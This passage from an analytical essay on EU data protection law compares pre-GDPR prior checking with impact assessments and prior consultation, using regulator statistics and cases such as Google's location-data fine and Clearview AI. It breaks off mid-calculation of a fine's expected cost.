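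The change shrinks the duty to consult because safeguards are meant to reduce risk, so most competent assessments should end with a residual risk that the controller considers acceptable. A controller that finds a high residual risk has a strong reason to add safeguards or drop the project before consulting the authority, which protects people without using the authority's time. But a controller that underestimates the danger, or overestimates its safeguards, also ends up with no duty to consult. The authority can disagree later, but only after people have been exposed to the risk, as in Skellefteå, where pupils had already been filmed when the Swedish authority objected.

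A list avoids this problem because it is usually much easier to tell whether a camera recognises faces than whether the remaining risk is high. But a list also catches harmless projects, and somebody has to keep it up to date. If controllers were honest and good at judging risk, the final rule would be more efficient than a list, because only the hard cases would reach the authority.

### Did the reasons support both changes?

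The EU made two separate changes. It stopped requiring controllers to report ordinary processing, and it reduced the number of risky projects that authorities would see in advance. The official reasons mostly concern the first change. In recital 89 (reproduced on GDPR.eu), the legislators object to "indiscriminate" notification, but they do not explain there why the controller's view of its own safeguards should decide whether the authority hears about a risky project.

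The lack of benefit to individuals was a good reason to end general notification. Nobody had measured the benefit carefully, but the regulators who reported that it was lacking had no obvious motive to play down their own work. However, the failure of a register that few people read is weak evidence about whether an official can improve a risky plan by studying it.

The differences between countries were also a serious problem. The European Commission described an online mapping service, clearly similar to Street View, that had to notify authorities in only some countries. Some authorities punished the service, while others found it lawful. A single European list and form would have removed much of this inconsistency while keeping advance notice. National lists would have brought back some of the inconsistency, though the Commission's proposal required authorities to coordinate any list that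 affected several countries.

The objections to examining risky cases were about delay, proportionality and the regulators' capacity. These concerns were reasonable, and the authorities shared the one about capacity, but they were predictions about the new proposal. The European Commission did not test them against the thousands of prior checks already taking place each year. Its assessment includes what a check cost the controller in paperwork, but not how long checks took, how many projects they changed or stopped, or whether those changes prevented harm. The Commission had recommended keeping prior checks for risky processing, so the later decision to narrow them looks more like a political compromise over the burden on controllers than a response to evidence that the checks had failed.

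## What replaced prior checking, and is it used?

A controller makes a series of judgements on its own before it reaches prior consultation. Suppose a hospital wants to buy software that marks possible tumours on chest X-rays. The supplier runs the software on its own servers, so the images would leave the hospital, and the supplier would like to keep copies to improve the product. Articles 35 and 36 of the GDPR determine whether the hospital has to tell the data protection authority about this plan before it first uses the software on a patient.

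### How the hospital decides

The hospital first asks whether the plan is likely to create a high risk. The answer is fairly clear here, because Article 35 always requires an impact assessment for large-scale use of health data. A small clinic with the same software could reasonably be unsure, since the GDPR does not say how many patients make a "large scale". A controller that decides a high risk is unlikely can skip the assessment and has no duty to tell the authority anything.

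The hospital then writes its assessment, with advice from its data protection officer. The supplier might reuse the images in ways patients never expected, or a hacker might steal them. The software might miss more tumours in patients who differ from those in its training data, and radiologists might look less carefully at images it has passed. The hospital needs information from the supplier to assess these dangers, such as test results for different groups of patients, so the quality of its assessment depends partly on what the supplier discloses.

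The next step is to set out safeguards. The hospital could remove names from the images before sending them, forbid the supplier from reusing the images, and have a radiologist read every X-ray, whatever the software reports.

Finally, the hospital judges the residual risk. Suppose it rated a missed tumour as a severe harm that was fairly likely without safeguards. With a radiologist reading every image, it changes "fairly likely" to "unlikely", and the overall risk drops from high to medium. The GDPR sets no numerical threshold for high risk. The duty to consult depends on the new rating, which in turn depends on how carefully radiologists will read images that the software has already cleared. The hospital can hardly know that before it has used the software for a while.

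At each step, the hospital makes a decision that can keep the plan from reaching the authority:

| Step | What the hospital decides | When the authority does not hear of the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | Whether a high risk is likely | The hospital thinks it is not |
| Impact assessment | Which dangers to count | It overlooks the serious one |
| Safeguards | What to do about them | It expects more from a safeguard than the safeguard delivers |
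| Residual risk | Whether the remaining risk is high | It considers the risk acceptable |
| Consultation | Whether to consult, redesign or give up | It redesigns or gives up |

The authority therefore receives the same thing, namely nothing, from a hospital that has reduced the risk and from one that has underestimated it.

### What happens if the hospital consults

If the hospital still finds a high risk, Article 36 of the GDPR requires it to send the authority the impact assessment, the purposes and means of the processing, the planned safeguards and, where relevant, an account of who is responsible for what. The authority can ask for anything else it needs.

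The authority then has eight weeks to respond. If the hospital files on 4 January 2027, the deadline is 1 March. The authority can take another six weeks for a complex case, until 12 April, but it must tell the hospital about the extension and give reasons by 4 February. It can also pause the deadline while it waits for information. If it asks for the supplier's test results and the hospital needs five weeks to get them, the extended deadline moves to 17 May, more than four months after the filing.

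If the authority thinks the plan would break the law, it must give written advice within this period, and it may use its ordinary powers, up to a ban on the processing. If it finds nothing wrong, the article does not require it to say so. The hospital can start once the period ends, but without an approval. Under Recital 94, an authority that did not react in time can still intervene later, even with a ban.

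If the hospital consults, it therefore has to make a detailed disclosure and wait some months, and it may get no answer. A licence applicant also has to disclose and wait, but gets permission if the application succeeds.

### How many controllers have consulted?

The best cross-country figures date from October 2020, almost two and a half years after the GDPR began to apply. *The requests for prior consultation* (Osiej and Czarnecki, 2020) reports what authorities told the Polish data protection portal GDPR.pl. It covers only the authorities that replied. The table adds requests per million inhabitants, based on rounded 2020 populations.

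| Country | Requests for prior consultation | Requests per million people | Fines imposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | 90 | 16 | 5 |
| Croatia | 35 | 9 | not given |
| Sweden | 30 | 3 | not given |
| United Kingdom | 10 | 0.1 | 3 |
| Latvia | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Iceland | 5 | 14 | 2 |
| Germany | 1 | 0.01 | 26 |

These seven countries had received 176 requests in total, while EU countries had reported roughly 15,000 prior checks for 2009 alone. The figures cover different countries, but the gap is too large for that to matter much. Even if each of the two dozen or so other countries that applied the GDPR had received as many requests a year as Finland, the annual total would have been just under 1,000.

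The German figure might be too low, because Germany has separate authorities in its federal states and a single reply may not have covered them all. Even so, a few missing requests would not bring Germany close to the Finnish rate.

Nobody seems to have repeated the exercise on this scale. The European Commission could have done so in 2023, when it sent every national authority a long questionnaire for its review of the GDPR. The form that the Slovak authority completed for the Commission's *Report on the application of the GDPR under Article 97* (2023) has questions about complaints, investigations, fines and court cases, but none about prior consultations. It includes a question about how often the authority had warned a controller that planned processing was likely to break the law, which is another way to intervene early. The authority replied that it kept no such statistics.

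### Why so few?

The most favourable explanation for the low number of consultations is that impact assessments work. Controllers find the danger, fix it and have no reason to consult. This is consistent with what the Polish authority told Osiej and Czarnecki, that consultation was for an "exceptional situation" in which a controller could not find a suitable way to process the data securely.

The differences between countries are too large for better safeguards to explain, though. Finnish controllers consulted more than a thousand times as often per head as German ones, and it is hard to believe that the German ones reduced risk a thousand times better. Much of the variation must come from how controllers in each country understood the duty, what national law or the authority encouraged them to send, and what the authority counted as a request.

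Poor assessments are a second explanation, since a controller that never identifies a high risk will not find that one remains. Osiej and Czarnecki considered this likely, and the Polish authority's experience gives it some support. The first Polish request, in October 2018, lacked a valid power of attorney and some of the required contents, so the authority gave no advice. It later received a few letters headed "request for prior consultation" that were actually general questions about data protection. By October 2020, it had not given advice on any request. Controllers who misunderstand the last step of the procedure may well have trouble with the earlier ones, but a few bad requests are weak evidence about the assessments that controllers did not send to the authority.

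The third explanation is that controllers are afraid to consult the authority. Osiej and Czarnecki wrote that, in their own practice, Polish managers were reluctant to approach an authority that had begun to impose fines. A controller that consults has to hand over a document in which it admits that its plan is dangerous and that it cannot fix the problem, and the authority can then ban the plan. Osiej and Czarnecki thought this fear was mistaken because, in practice, a binding opinion removes the risk of a later finding against the controller. That seems too optimistic, since Article 36 provides for advice rather than approval and requires the authority to give it only when it objects.

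Osiej and Czarnecki compared requests with fines to test whether fines discourage consultation. Finland had 90 requests and five fines, Germany had one request and 26 fines, and Poland had no completed consultations and nine fines. They saw a link in several countries but acknowledged that Britain did not fit and that they had too little data to establish a cause. Adjusting for population weakens the case further. Iceland issued only two fines, but that is well over ten times Germany's rate per head, and Icelandic controllers still consulted about as readily as Finnish ones. Osiej and Czarnecki also noted that the link could run the other way, because a controller that gets good advice early may avoid a fine.

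Fear may well keep some controllers from consulting the regulator, but the number of fines is not evidence of this. To decide between the explanations, independent experts could judge whether a high risk remained in a random sample of the impact assessments that controllers never sent in. If the experts mostly agreed with the controllers, the low number of consultations would be good news.

### Prior checking at the EU institutions

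The EU's own institutions make a better comparison than the national figures, because one regulator supervised largely the same bodies before and after the reform. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how the European Commission, the European Parliament, EU agencies and similar bodies use personal data. The directive and the GDPR do not cover these bodies. Until 11 December 2018, a 2001 regulation required them to submit risky processing to the EDPS for prior checking. A new regulation then replaced prior checking with impact assessments and prior consultation, modelled on the GDPR's.

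The old duty depended mainly on what kind of processing an institution planned. It covered, among other things, health data, suspected offences, and any evaluation of a person's ability, efficiency or conduct. An institution had to notify the EDPS of such processing however good it thought its safeguards were. The EDPS then had two months to give an opinion and could extend the deadline once, by up to two months. If it missed the deadline, the law treated its opinion as favourable. According to the EDPS, this had never happened by the end of 2013.

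The EDPS published the yearly figures in its report for 2018:

| Year | Notifications for prior checking | Opinions |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 65 | 42 |
| 2006 | 63 | 66 |
| 2007 | 176 | 131 |
| 2008 | 128 | 120 |
| 2009 | 110 | 110 |
| 2010 | 89 | 55 |
| 2011 | 164 | 71 |
| 2012 | 119 | 71 |
| 2013 | 272 | 91 |
| 2014 | 80 | 144 |
| 2015 | 65 | 67 |
| 2016 | 65 | 52 |
| 2017 | 124 | 58 |
| 2018 | 10 | 90 |

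The EDPS received an average of 117 notifications a year from 2005 to 2017, with peaks mostly due to deadlines. The first EDPS took office in January 2004, almost three years after the regulation came into force, so the institutions were already running many risky systems. The EDPS accepted notifications of these systems too, although it admits that this had no legal basis. It twice gave institutions a deadline to clear the backlog, and received 138 notifications in June and July 2013, around the second deadline.

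In most prior checks, therefore, the EDPS examined a system that the institution was already using. According to its *Annual Report 2008*, only 18 of the 109 cases the EDPS dealt with that year concerned processing that had not yet begun.

The institutions also failed to notify everything they should have. *Databescherming EU instellingen verbeterd, maar nog niet optimaal*, a summary of one of the EDPS's compliance reviews, records that only four institutions had notified all their existing processing that needed a prior check. The others had submitted half of theirs on average, and the agencies generally did worse. A fairly clear legal test was evidently not enough to ensure notification, even by public bodies with data protection officers. However, the EDPS knew all the bodies it supervised and could pursue the missing notifications. The German authorities could not do this, because they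 faced an unknown number of unregistered controllers.

### What the EDPS spent its time on

Most of the EDPS's prior checking concerned routine staff files. Of the 105 opinions the EDPS counted in 2008, 53 dealt with evaluating staff, including recruitment, promotion and early retirement, and another 28 concerned medical files. Later charts give 120 opinions for that year, perhaps because they include other kinds of reply. In 2017, by the EDPS's count, administrative procedures made up 83 per cent of notifications. Every institution recruits and appraises people, so the EDPS kept examining much the same procedure.

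The EDPS partly remedied the problem by grouping similar files. Its *Annual Report 2010* describes how it wrote guidelines on a subject, collected the agencies' notifications and answered them together. One opinion on recruitment, in May 2009, covered 12 agencies. In 2013, eight joint opinions dealt with 36 notifications. This resembled the CNIL's solution for whistleblowing hotlines, except that the agencies still sent in their files and the regulator still looked at them.

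The delays were long, mostly because the EDPS was waiting for the institutions. In 2008, it took an average of 55 days to draft an opinion, within its two-month limit. But it also suspended cases for an average of 122 days, up from 30 in 2005, while it waited for further information or for comments on a draft. At least one case was suspended for 524 days, which the EDPS called unacceptable.

An average case took about six months in total, and the institution was responsible for most of that time. If a system was already operating, the wait delayed only the improvements to it. The wait would have mattered more to someone planning a new system, who would also have had more reason to answer quickly. The published averages combine both kinds of case, so they are a poor guide to how long a check would take if it were done before a system started operating.

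The EDPS rarely objected to a project outright. Its opinions usually concluded that the processing did not seem to break the rules, provided the institution followed certain recommendations. The institution then had three months to report what it had done. By the end of 2013, the EDPS had not needed to open enforcement proceedings over any of its recommendations, because the institutions had chosen to follow them.

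Some of this advice was substantial. The European Central Bank, for example, introduced a system that scanned the irises of people entering its most secure areas. The EDPS recommended that the bank reconsider its choice of technology, store the scans on individual chips instead of in a central database, and provide an alternative for people whose eyes the system could not read.

In a later case at the same bank, the EDPS checked whether its recommendations had been followed. The bank wanted a contractor to track what people said about it on social media, and the EDPS gave its opinion in March 2018. The EDPS reported that inspectors who visited that November found that the bank had followed the recommendations and that its communication team now used almost entirely aggregated data. This is better evidence than a promise in a letter, but it required both an examination of the plan and a separate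 inspection of the system in use.

In one 2013 case, the EDPS asked an institution to withdraw its notification because the project had changed substantially during development and no longer matched the notification's description.

### What changed after 2018

The number of cases then fell sharply. The European Commission's *First report on the application of the Data Protection Regulation* (2022) gives two sets of figures for the first three years of the new rules, one from a survey that 56 EU bodies answered and the other from the EDPS.

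| | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutions accepted the residual risk | 30 | 50 | 77 |
| Institutions consulted the EDPS under the formal procedure | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Institutions abandoned the project | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Prior consultations recorded by the EDPS | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| General consultations recorded by the EDPS | 75 | 59 | 52 |

The institutions reported 11 prior consultations over the three years, and the EDPS recorded five. The European Commission printed both figures in the same annex without reconciling them. Some institutions may have counted informal requests for advice, or requests that the EDPS thought did not meet the legal test, much as Polish controllers called ordinary questions prior consultations. Assigning some consultations to different years would not explain a difference of six in the three-year total.

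On either count, consultation was rare. The institutions reported 172 outcomes in total and accepted the residual risk in 157 of them (91 per cent). Accepting it presumably means that the institution considered the remaining risk tolerable. It does not mean that the institution knowingly went ahead with a high risk, which would have required consultation.

The four abandoned projects count in favour of self-assessment, since in each case an institution seems to have examined its own plan and dropped it without a regulator's order. By 2021, however, institutions were accepting the risk in 77 cases a year and abandoning none. The rise could reflect better safeguards, more assessments of moderately risky projects, or a growing habit of approving whatever the institution wanted. Outsiders cannot easily tell which, because 84 per cent of the institutions publish none of their impact assessments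 and only one institution publishes them in full.

The EDPS still had some contact with new projects. The institutions asked it for general advice 186 times in those three years, and the European Commission reports that the questions shifted from staff management towards the institutions' main public tasks, which is roughly what the reform was supposed to achieve. But the contact was largely voluntary, so an institution with an awkward project could avoid it. Some institutions also complained that the advice came too late.

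There is also little sign so far that the EDPS used the time it saved to inspect more. It carried out five inspections and audits in 2018, nine in 2019, and four in each of 2020 and 2021. The European Commission attributes the fall to the pandemic, which made visits difficult, so the figures for those last two years are weak evidence either way.

### How much advance checking did the reform remove?

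Comparing 124 notifications in 2017 with four consultations in 2021 makes the change look larger than it was. If 83 per cent of the 2017 notifications were routine, about 21 concerned the institutions' main tasks, and some of those systems were probably already running. In 2008, when the EDPS reported how many systems were already running, 18 cases reached it before the system started, and several of these were about minor matters such as flexitime. So probably fewer than 20 notifications a year were both important and early enough to stop a system from starting. After the reform, there were three to five prior consultations a year, according to the institutions' own figures.

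So the EDPS lost mostly files that it had little need to see, and perhaps a dozen or so a year that it might have wanted. That is a much smaller change than the totals suggest, and it supports the argument that the old list of risky processing was too broad. The list treated staff appraisals and databases of fraud suspects as the same kind of risk, so the EDPS had to review many low-risk files.

But the new rule has the opposite weakness. In 2021, institutions accepted the residual risk in 77 assessments, each of which probably concerned processing that the institution itself had first considered likely to be high-risk. The EDPS might have agreed with the institution in nearly all of them, but it did not have to see any of the assessments before the processing began, and the published figures don't show how many it later examined.

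One compromise would have been to keep the automatic trigger but shorten the list. The EDPS could have removed recruitment and appraisal from the list by approving standard procedures for them, and kept the duty for new databases, surveillance and similar cases. The legislators rejected this for most controllers but adopted something similar for the police.

### Europol's wider duty to consult

The EDPS has supervised Europol, the EU's police agency, since May 2017. A special chapter of the 2018 regulation now applies to the data Europol uses in its police work, and Europol's own regulation adds rules, as the European Commission explains.

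Under Article 90 of the 2018 regulation, which belongs to that chapter, an agency planning a new filing system must consult the EDPS in the familiar case where the impact assessment indicates a high risk, and also where the type of processing itself involves a high risk, in particular because it uses new technologies, mechanisms or procedures. The EDPS may also draw up a list of processing that always requires consultation.

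Suppose Europol wants to build a new database to match suspects' faces. Even if it concluded that its safeguards reduced the residual risk to an acceptable level, it might still have to consult the EDPS, because face matching could be a high-risk type of processing whatever the safeguards. Europol has some discretion over what counts as high-risk, but the EDPS can remove that discretion for face matching by adding it to the list of processing that requires consultation.

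The duty is still not a licence, because Europol may begin processing once the EDPS's time to give advice has run out. The EDPS has six weeks, which it can extend by a month. Since 2022, Europol has also been allowed to start particularly urgent processing before the consultation ends. The EDPS can, however, order Europol to make its processing comply with the law, and can fine it.

Treating police agencies differently makes sense because supervision after the fact depends heavily on complaints, leaks and visible harm. A suspect usually does not know that Europol has a file on him, so he cannot complain about it the way a patient can about a hospital's handling of her X-rays. The case for early contact is therefore stronger where the people affected are unlikely to notice anything.

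### Authorisations that remain

A few parts of European data protection law still require actual approval. Some transfers of personal data by EU institutions to countries or organisations outside the EU need the EDPS's authorisation. The European Commission's figures show one such authorisation in 2019, none in 2020 and four in 2021. They do not include refusals or processing times, so they show only that very few authorisations were granted.

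A case from before the reform shows how such an approval can work alongside a broader check. The EU's anti-fraud office, OLAF, planned a database through which it and its international partners could find out whether another authority held information relevant to an investigation. It notified the EDPS in March 2012, well before the database was ready, and the two bodies worked more or less in parallel. This allowed OLAF to revise the design while it was still easy to change. The EDPS recommended much tighter conditions for searching the database and at least yearly reviews of its accuracy. It also required OLAF to apply separately for authorisation of the transfers, the only step that needed formal approval, because they would put the data beyond the reach of EU law.

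France has a much broader scheme for health research. Under the French data protection act, a research team can start a study once it declares that the study follows one of the CNIL's standard methodologies. A study that does not follow one needs the CNIL's authorisation. The CNIL has two months to decide and can extend this once by another two. If it does not decide in time, the law generally treats the application as approved, provided the expert committee that reviewed the study beforehand gave a favourable opinion.

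This rule on silence makes the scheme different from an ordinary licence, because a study that satisfied the committee can go ahead even if a slow regulator has not examined it. The rule gives researchers some protection from delay but makes patients depend more on the committee. The EDPS worked for years under a similar rule without ever letting a case through by default, but it could suspend the deadline whenever it needed more information, and in 2008 it did so for an average of four months per case.

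## How often does GDPR enforcement follow, and how long does it take?

Few risky plans now reach an authority in advance, so people depend mostly on what authorities do once processing has begun. The newest figures come from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where national authorities coordinate their work and settle disputes. The country totals in the EDPB's *Clarity in action* (2026) add up to 2,161 fines in 2025, worth €1.16 billion, but the accompanying text gives €1.146 billion. The difference is close to Poland's total, so the Polish figures may have arrived late.

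### Who imposes the fines, and on whom?

| Country | Fines in 2025 | Total | Average fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slovakia | 542 | €0.5 million | €865 |
| Germany | 499 | €48.1 million | €96,000 |
| Spain | 324 | €45.2 million | €140,000 |
| France | 84 | €486.9 million | €5.8 million |
| Ireland | 4 | €530.8 million | €132.7 million |
| 25 other countries | 708 | €49.5 million | €70,000 |

Three fines made up about 87 per cent of the EDPB's total. Ireland fined TikTok €530 million for transferring Europeans' data to China, and France fined Google €325 million and the clothing retailer Shein €150 million. The French fines enforced rules on cookies and e-mail advertising that come from a separate privacy law, so the total includes more than GDPR fines.

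GDPR fines across Europe since 2018 had reached €7.1 billion by the start of 2026, according to a survey by the law firm DLA Piper reported by RTÉ, and Ireland had imposed eight of the ten largest. *Fines*, a list published by Ireland's Data Protection Commission, showed a total of €4.04 billion in April 2026. Meta (including Instagram and WhatsApp), TikTok and LinkedIn accounted for 99.9 per cent of it. All the other fines, on banks, universities, councils, health bodies and Twitter, came to less than €4 million.

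Ireland's share is so large because of the GDPR's "one-stop shop". When a company processes data across borders, one national authority leads the case, normally the one in the country where the company has its main EU establishment. Many American technology companies have theirs in Dublin. The lead authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned. If they object and the lead authority disagrees, the EDPB issues a binding decision. Most of the total value of GDPR fines therefore comes from one lead authority's cases against a handful of companies, decided with some pressure from its peers.

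### Fines per complaint and fines per investigation

In January 2025 the campaign group noyb, which brings privacy complaints across Europe, calculated that about 1.3 per cent of cases before data protection authorities from 2018 to 2023 ended in a fine. The European Commission's *Second Report on the application of the General Data Protection Regulation* (2024) counts more than 100,000 complaints a year and about 6,680 fines in total. If the fines cover roughly five and a half years, authorities imposed about 1.2 fines for every 100 complaints, a similar rate.

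The same report counts more than 20,000 investigations that authorities opened on their own initiative. If every fine had come from one of these, about 33 per cent of the investigations would have led to a fine. That figure is a rough upper limit, because many of the fines began with a complaint.

Ireland's figures for 2025 show how much the enforcement rate depends on which cases are counted. The Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) records four large-scale inquiries that ended in a final decision, and all four decisions included a fine.

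| What the four fines are divided by | Number in 2025 | Fines per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| New cases, including requests for advice | 16,160 | 0.02 |
| Cases that became formal complaints | 3,385 | 0.12 |
| Complaints concluded | 2,569 | 0.16 |
| Large-scale inquiries concluded | 4 | 100 |

None of these rates was calculated by following the same cases from beginning to end. The four inquiries had all opened years earlier, and most of the 16,160 contacts could never have led to a fine. Even the Irish authority confuses two of the categories in its foreword, which describes the 45 per cent rise in all new cases as a rise in complaints. Formal complaints rose by 27 per cent.

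Most complaints also concern matters much less serious than a dangerous new system. In Ireland, 42 per cent came from people unhappy with how an organisation had responded to their request for a copy of their data, and another 17 per cent concerned requests to erase data. The Data Protection Commission found that most access disputes began with another problem, such as a quarrel with an employer or poor customer service. A fine would rarely be a sensible response to such complaints, so a low rate of fines per complaint is weak evidence that authorities are lenient.

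A high rate of fines per investigation is equally weak evidence that authorities are strict, because they tend to investigate where something already looks wrong. The useful figure for a comparison with licensing would be the share of seriously unlawful processing that an authority finds and stops. Nobody can calculate that share, because the total amount of unlawful processing is unknown.

Fines are only one possible outcome. Authorities had settled more than 20,000 complaints amicably by the time of the European Commission's report, and they also issue warnings, reprimands and orders. In 2022, German authorities adopted 3,261 decisions imposing corrective measures, compared with 774 in Spain and 17 in the Netherlands. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2020) noted that an order can matter more than a fine, since a company that has to stop using certain data may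 lose a whole product. It also reported that 13 authorities had already limited or banned some processing by November 2019. But there seems to be no European count of how many such orders stopped a risky system, or how soon they did so.

### Google's location data

The largest Irish decision of 2026 shows how long the full process can take. In November 2018, consumer groups in several countries complained that Google pushed people into letting it track their movements. The Irish authority opened an inquiry in February 2020. Duball explains in *Ireland's DPC fines Google 403M euros to close 2020 location data inquiry* that the authority ran this as an inquiry of its own volition, so the statistics don't count it as a complaint case. However, The Irish Times' *Google fine of more than €400m a win for data protection watchdogs* (2026) connects the decision to complaints from as far back as 2018.

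The authority announced a €403 million fine on 21 September 2026. It found that Google had processed location data unlawfully or unfairly through two account settings, one that recorded web and app activity and another that mapped where people had been with their phones. It also objected to an Android feature that makes location more accurate. Fortune's *Google fined €403 million by EU over location data privacy violations* (2026) reports that the inquiry covered the period from May 2018, when the GDPR took effect, to February 2020.

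The decision therefore came more than six and a half years after the conduct it covered ended. Google replied that the case concerned "historical policies that have since been updated" and that it had changed its practices from 2019 onwards. If so, the complaints and the inquiry may have helped prompt those changes long before the fine, although Google had other reasons to change, including bad publicity.

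By 9 November, Google had gone to court. The Irish Times' *Google challenges €403m fine over processing of user location data* (2026) reports that Google is challenging eight findings of infringement. Under Irish law, Google does not have to pay until a court confirms the fine, and it has paid nothing eight years after the first complaints.

Google could operate its location settings throughout the inquiry and can keep its money during the appeal. If it had needed a licence for the settings, these delays would have harmed it.

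GDPR enforcement can avoid such delays. Noyb and the French group La Quadrature du Net complained to the CNIL about Google's consent screens in May 2018. The CNIL fined Google €50 million in January 2019, and France's highest administrative court upheld the fine in June 2020, about two years after the complaints. The CNIL could act alone because it found that Google's Irish office did not yet have decision-making power over the processing, so the one-stop shop did not apply.

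### Are such delays typical?

Most complaints end far sooner. The European Commission reports a median time from receipt to closure of one to twelve months, depending on the country, with three months in Ireland. That median mostly reflects the many small disputes, so it is almost no guide to how long cases like Google's take.

The reference numbers in the Irish list of fines seem to contain the year and month in which each inquiry began, so they give a rough idea of how long large cases take. If that reading is right, ten listed inquiries into large technology companies took between 19 months and a little over six years to reach a decision, with a median of about three years. Google's inquiry took longer than any of these ten.

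The need to consult other countries explains only part of the delay. In December 2025 the Irish authority fined the University of Limerick €98,000 in an inquiry whose reference number dates from July 2019. Because the case concerned a university in one Irish city, it presumably required little consultation with other countries. The number of investigators also affects how long inquiries take.

Across Europe, the one-stop shop produces more decisions than it used to. By the end of 2019, lead authorities had submitted 141 draft decisions, of which 79 had become final. The EDPB counted 572 final decisions in 2025, and it adopted no binding decisions that year to settle disputes between authorities. But many of the final decisions record a settlement with one complainant, and Ireland reported 163 amicable resolutions through this procedure in 2025. The rise therefore does not necessarily mean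 that authorities are investigating large companies faster.

Appeals can then take longer than the investigation. Ireland fined LinkedIn €310 million in October 2024. By 2026, the Irish Supreme Court had agreed to hear an appeal on preliminary issues in LinkedIn's challenge (The Irish Times, *Supreme Court to hear appeal on preliminary issues arising in LinkedIn challenge*, 2026).

WhatsApp's case has taken longer still because it runs in two sets of courts. The Irish authority proposed a fine of €30 million to €50 million for failing to tell users clearly what happened to their data. Other authorities objected, the EDPB required a higher amount, and in August 2021 the Irish authority imposed €225 million. WhatsApp challenged the fine in the Irish courts and the EDPB's decision in the EU courts. The EU's General Court held that WhatsApp could not bring the EU challenge. WhatsApp appealed,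 and the Court of Justice gave its judgment in February 2026. Two months later, the Irish list still showed the fine as under appeal.

The Irish authority has itself sued the EDPB over three binding decisions that required it to investigate Meta's companies further, and it lost in January 2025. The one-stop shop lets other countries correct a lead authority they consider too lenient, but each correction creates another decision that someone can challenge.

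### What happens to the fines

The Irish authority had collected 21 of the 35 fines on its April 2026 list, or 60 per cent. These were worth about €20 million, which is half of one per cent of the total value, because every fine above €17 million was under appeal. A single payment by Meta in a 2022 case made up about 85 per cent of the money collected. The Google fine has since increased the amount outstanding. *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (Irish Times, 2026) put the total imposed at about €4.5 billion in September, with barely €20 million paid.

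An Irish fine becomes payable only once a court confirms it, and an appeal suspends collection, according to the Data Protection Commission. An uncollected fine therefore does not mean that a company is refusing to pay what it owes. A company has 28 days to appeal, according to The Irish Times' *How Ireland’s regulators are taking action against Big Tech* (2026). For a fine of several hundred million euros, the legal fees are small compared with what the company could save by winning, or even by paying several years later.

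Some published figures make the collection of fines look worse than it is. The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission owed more than €4 billion in fines* (2026) reports that companies had paid less than 10 per cent of the fines from 2020, but the Irish authority lists every fine from that year as collected. The newspaper's annual figures probably group payments by the year the money arrived rather than the year of the fine.

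Courts sometimes overturn fines. The European Commission's 2020 list of early successes included fines of €14.5 million on a German property company and €18 million on the Austrian postal service. An Austrian court annulled the postal service's fine later that year, and a Berlin court stopped the proceedings over the property company's fine in 2021. Both courts found that the authority had not attributed the breach to a particular person within the company. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 that the GDPR does not require this, so the Berlin authority had been right, but authorities had lost several years to the dispute.

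Companies can also challenge orders. Along with its fine, TikTok was banned from certain data transfers to China. The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission reconsidering TikTok data-transfer ban after court ruling* (2026) shows that the authority was reconsidering the ban about fourteen months after the original decision.

A licensing authority would also face appeals, and a court could find that it had refused a licence unlawfully, but the applicant would normally have to wait for the outcome.

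### Clearview AI

All these companies have offices, staff and customers in Europe, so they can expect to pay in the end if they lose. Clearview AI, an American company, has much less at stake there. It has copied billions of photographs of faces from websites and sells a search engine that police can use to identify a person from a picture.

The GDPR covers some companies with no establishment in the EU, including those that monitor the behaviour of people there. Such a company has no lead authority, so each country must act separately. Italy fined Clearview €20 million in early 2022, and Greece and France each fined it the same amount later that year. France added €5.2 million in 2023 because Clearview had not shown that it had complied with the first decision. The Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in September 2024. These penalties total almost €96 million, and Clearview is not known to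 have paid any of them.

The authorities mostly agreed about the law, and some of them acted fairly quickly. But Clearview has no European office to inspect and no known European assets to seize, and American courts do not generally enforce foreign penalties. The Dutch authority said it would look into whether it could hold the company's directors personally responsible. In October 2025, noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its managers.

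In Britain, which kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, even the regulator's jurisdiction was in dispute. The regulator fined Clearview £7.5 million in May 2022. A tribunal overturned the fine in October 2023 because Clearview's customers were foreign law enforcement bodies. A higher tribunal reversed that ruling two years later and sent the case back.

European regulators have had more success with Clearview's customers. In 2021 the Swedish authority fined the country's police for using the software, and the Dutch authority has warned that Dutch organisations are not allowed to use it. Action against customers can keep a product out of a market even if the company ignores the regulator, but it does not remove anyone's face from the database.

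Even if Europe had required a licence, it could not have forced Clearview to apply for one, just as it could not force the company to pay its fines. A licence would mainly have helped customers and their supervisors, who could have checked whether Clearview had one instead of analysing how it collected its photographs.

### New deadlines

To speed up slow cross-border cases, the European Commission proposed common procedural rules in July 2023, and Parliament and the Council adopted a regulation in late 2025. It entered into force on 1 January 2026 and applies from 2 April 2027.

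The regulation sets a general limit of 15 months for cross-border investigations, which the lead authority can extend by up to 12 months in the most complex cases. Simple cases handled through a lighter form of cooperation have a 12-month limit. The regulation also sets common rules for when authorities must accept a complaint and when the company and the complainant can give their views.

If the new limits had applied to the Google inquiry of February 2020, the investigation would have had to end by May 2021, or by May 2022 with the full extension. The decision came more than four years after the later date. The regulation does not limit how long the courts take, though, and appeals already account for much of the time between breach and payment.

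The amendments to the GDPR itself are a separate matter and are not yet law. The European Commission proposed them in November 2025 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, and governments agreed their position on them in October 2026. Hayes Solicitors' *EDPB 2025 Report Signals Shift Toward Simpler GDPR Compliance* describes the February 2026 opinion of the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor. Both bodies supported simpler rules but feared that the package would narrow the scope of data protection and create legal uncertainty.

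The proposed package would replace the national lists of processing that requires an impact assessment with EU-wide lists. Controllers would have to report data breaches to the authority only when the risk to people was high. The European Commission had already proposed in May 2025 to exempt many more small and medium-sized organisations from keeping records of their processing. None of these changes would bring back general notification, and less record-keeping would leave authorities with somewhat less to inspect afterwards.

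### What is a possible fine worth to a company?

After-the-fact enforcement protects people in advance only if companies expect it. Suppose a large company is considering a profitable practice that would break the GDPR. The fine in this example is close to Google's, and all the other numbers are assumptions:

- The chance that an authority discovers the breach and imposes a fine is 50 per cent.
- The chance that the fine survives the appeals is 80 per cent.
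- The fine is €400 million, payable without interest ten years after the practice begins.
- The company could earn 8 per cent a year on the money in the meantime.

The expected payment is the fine multiplied by both chances:

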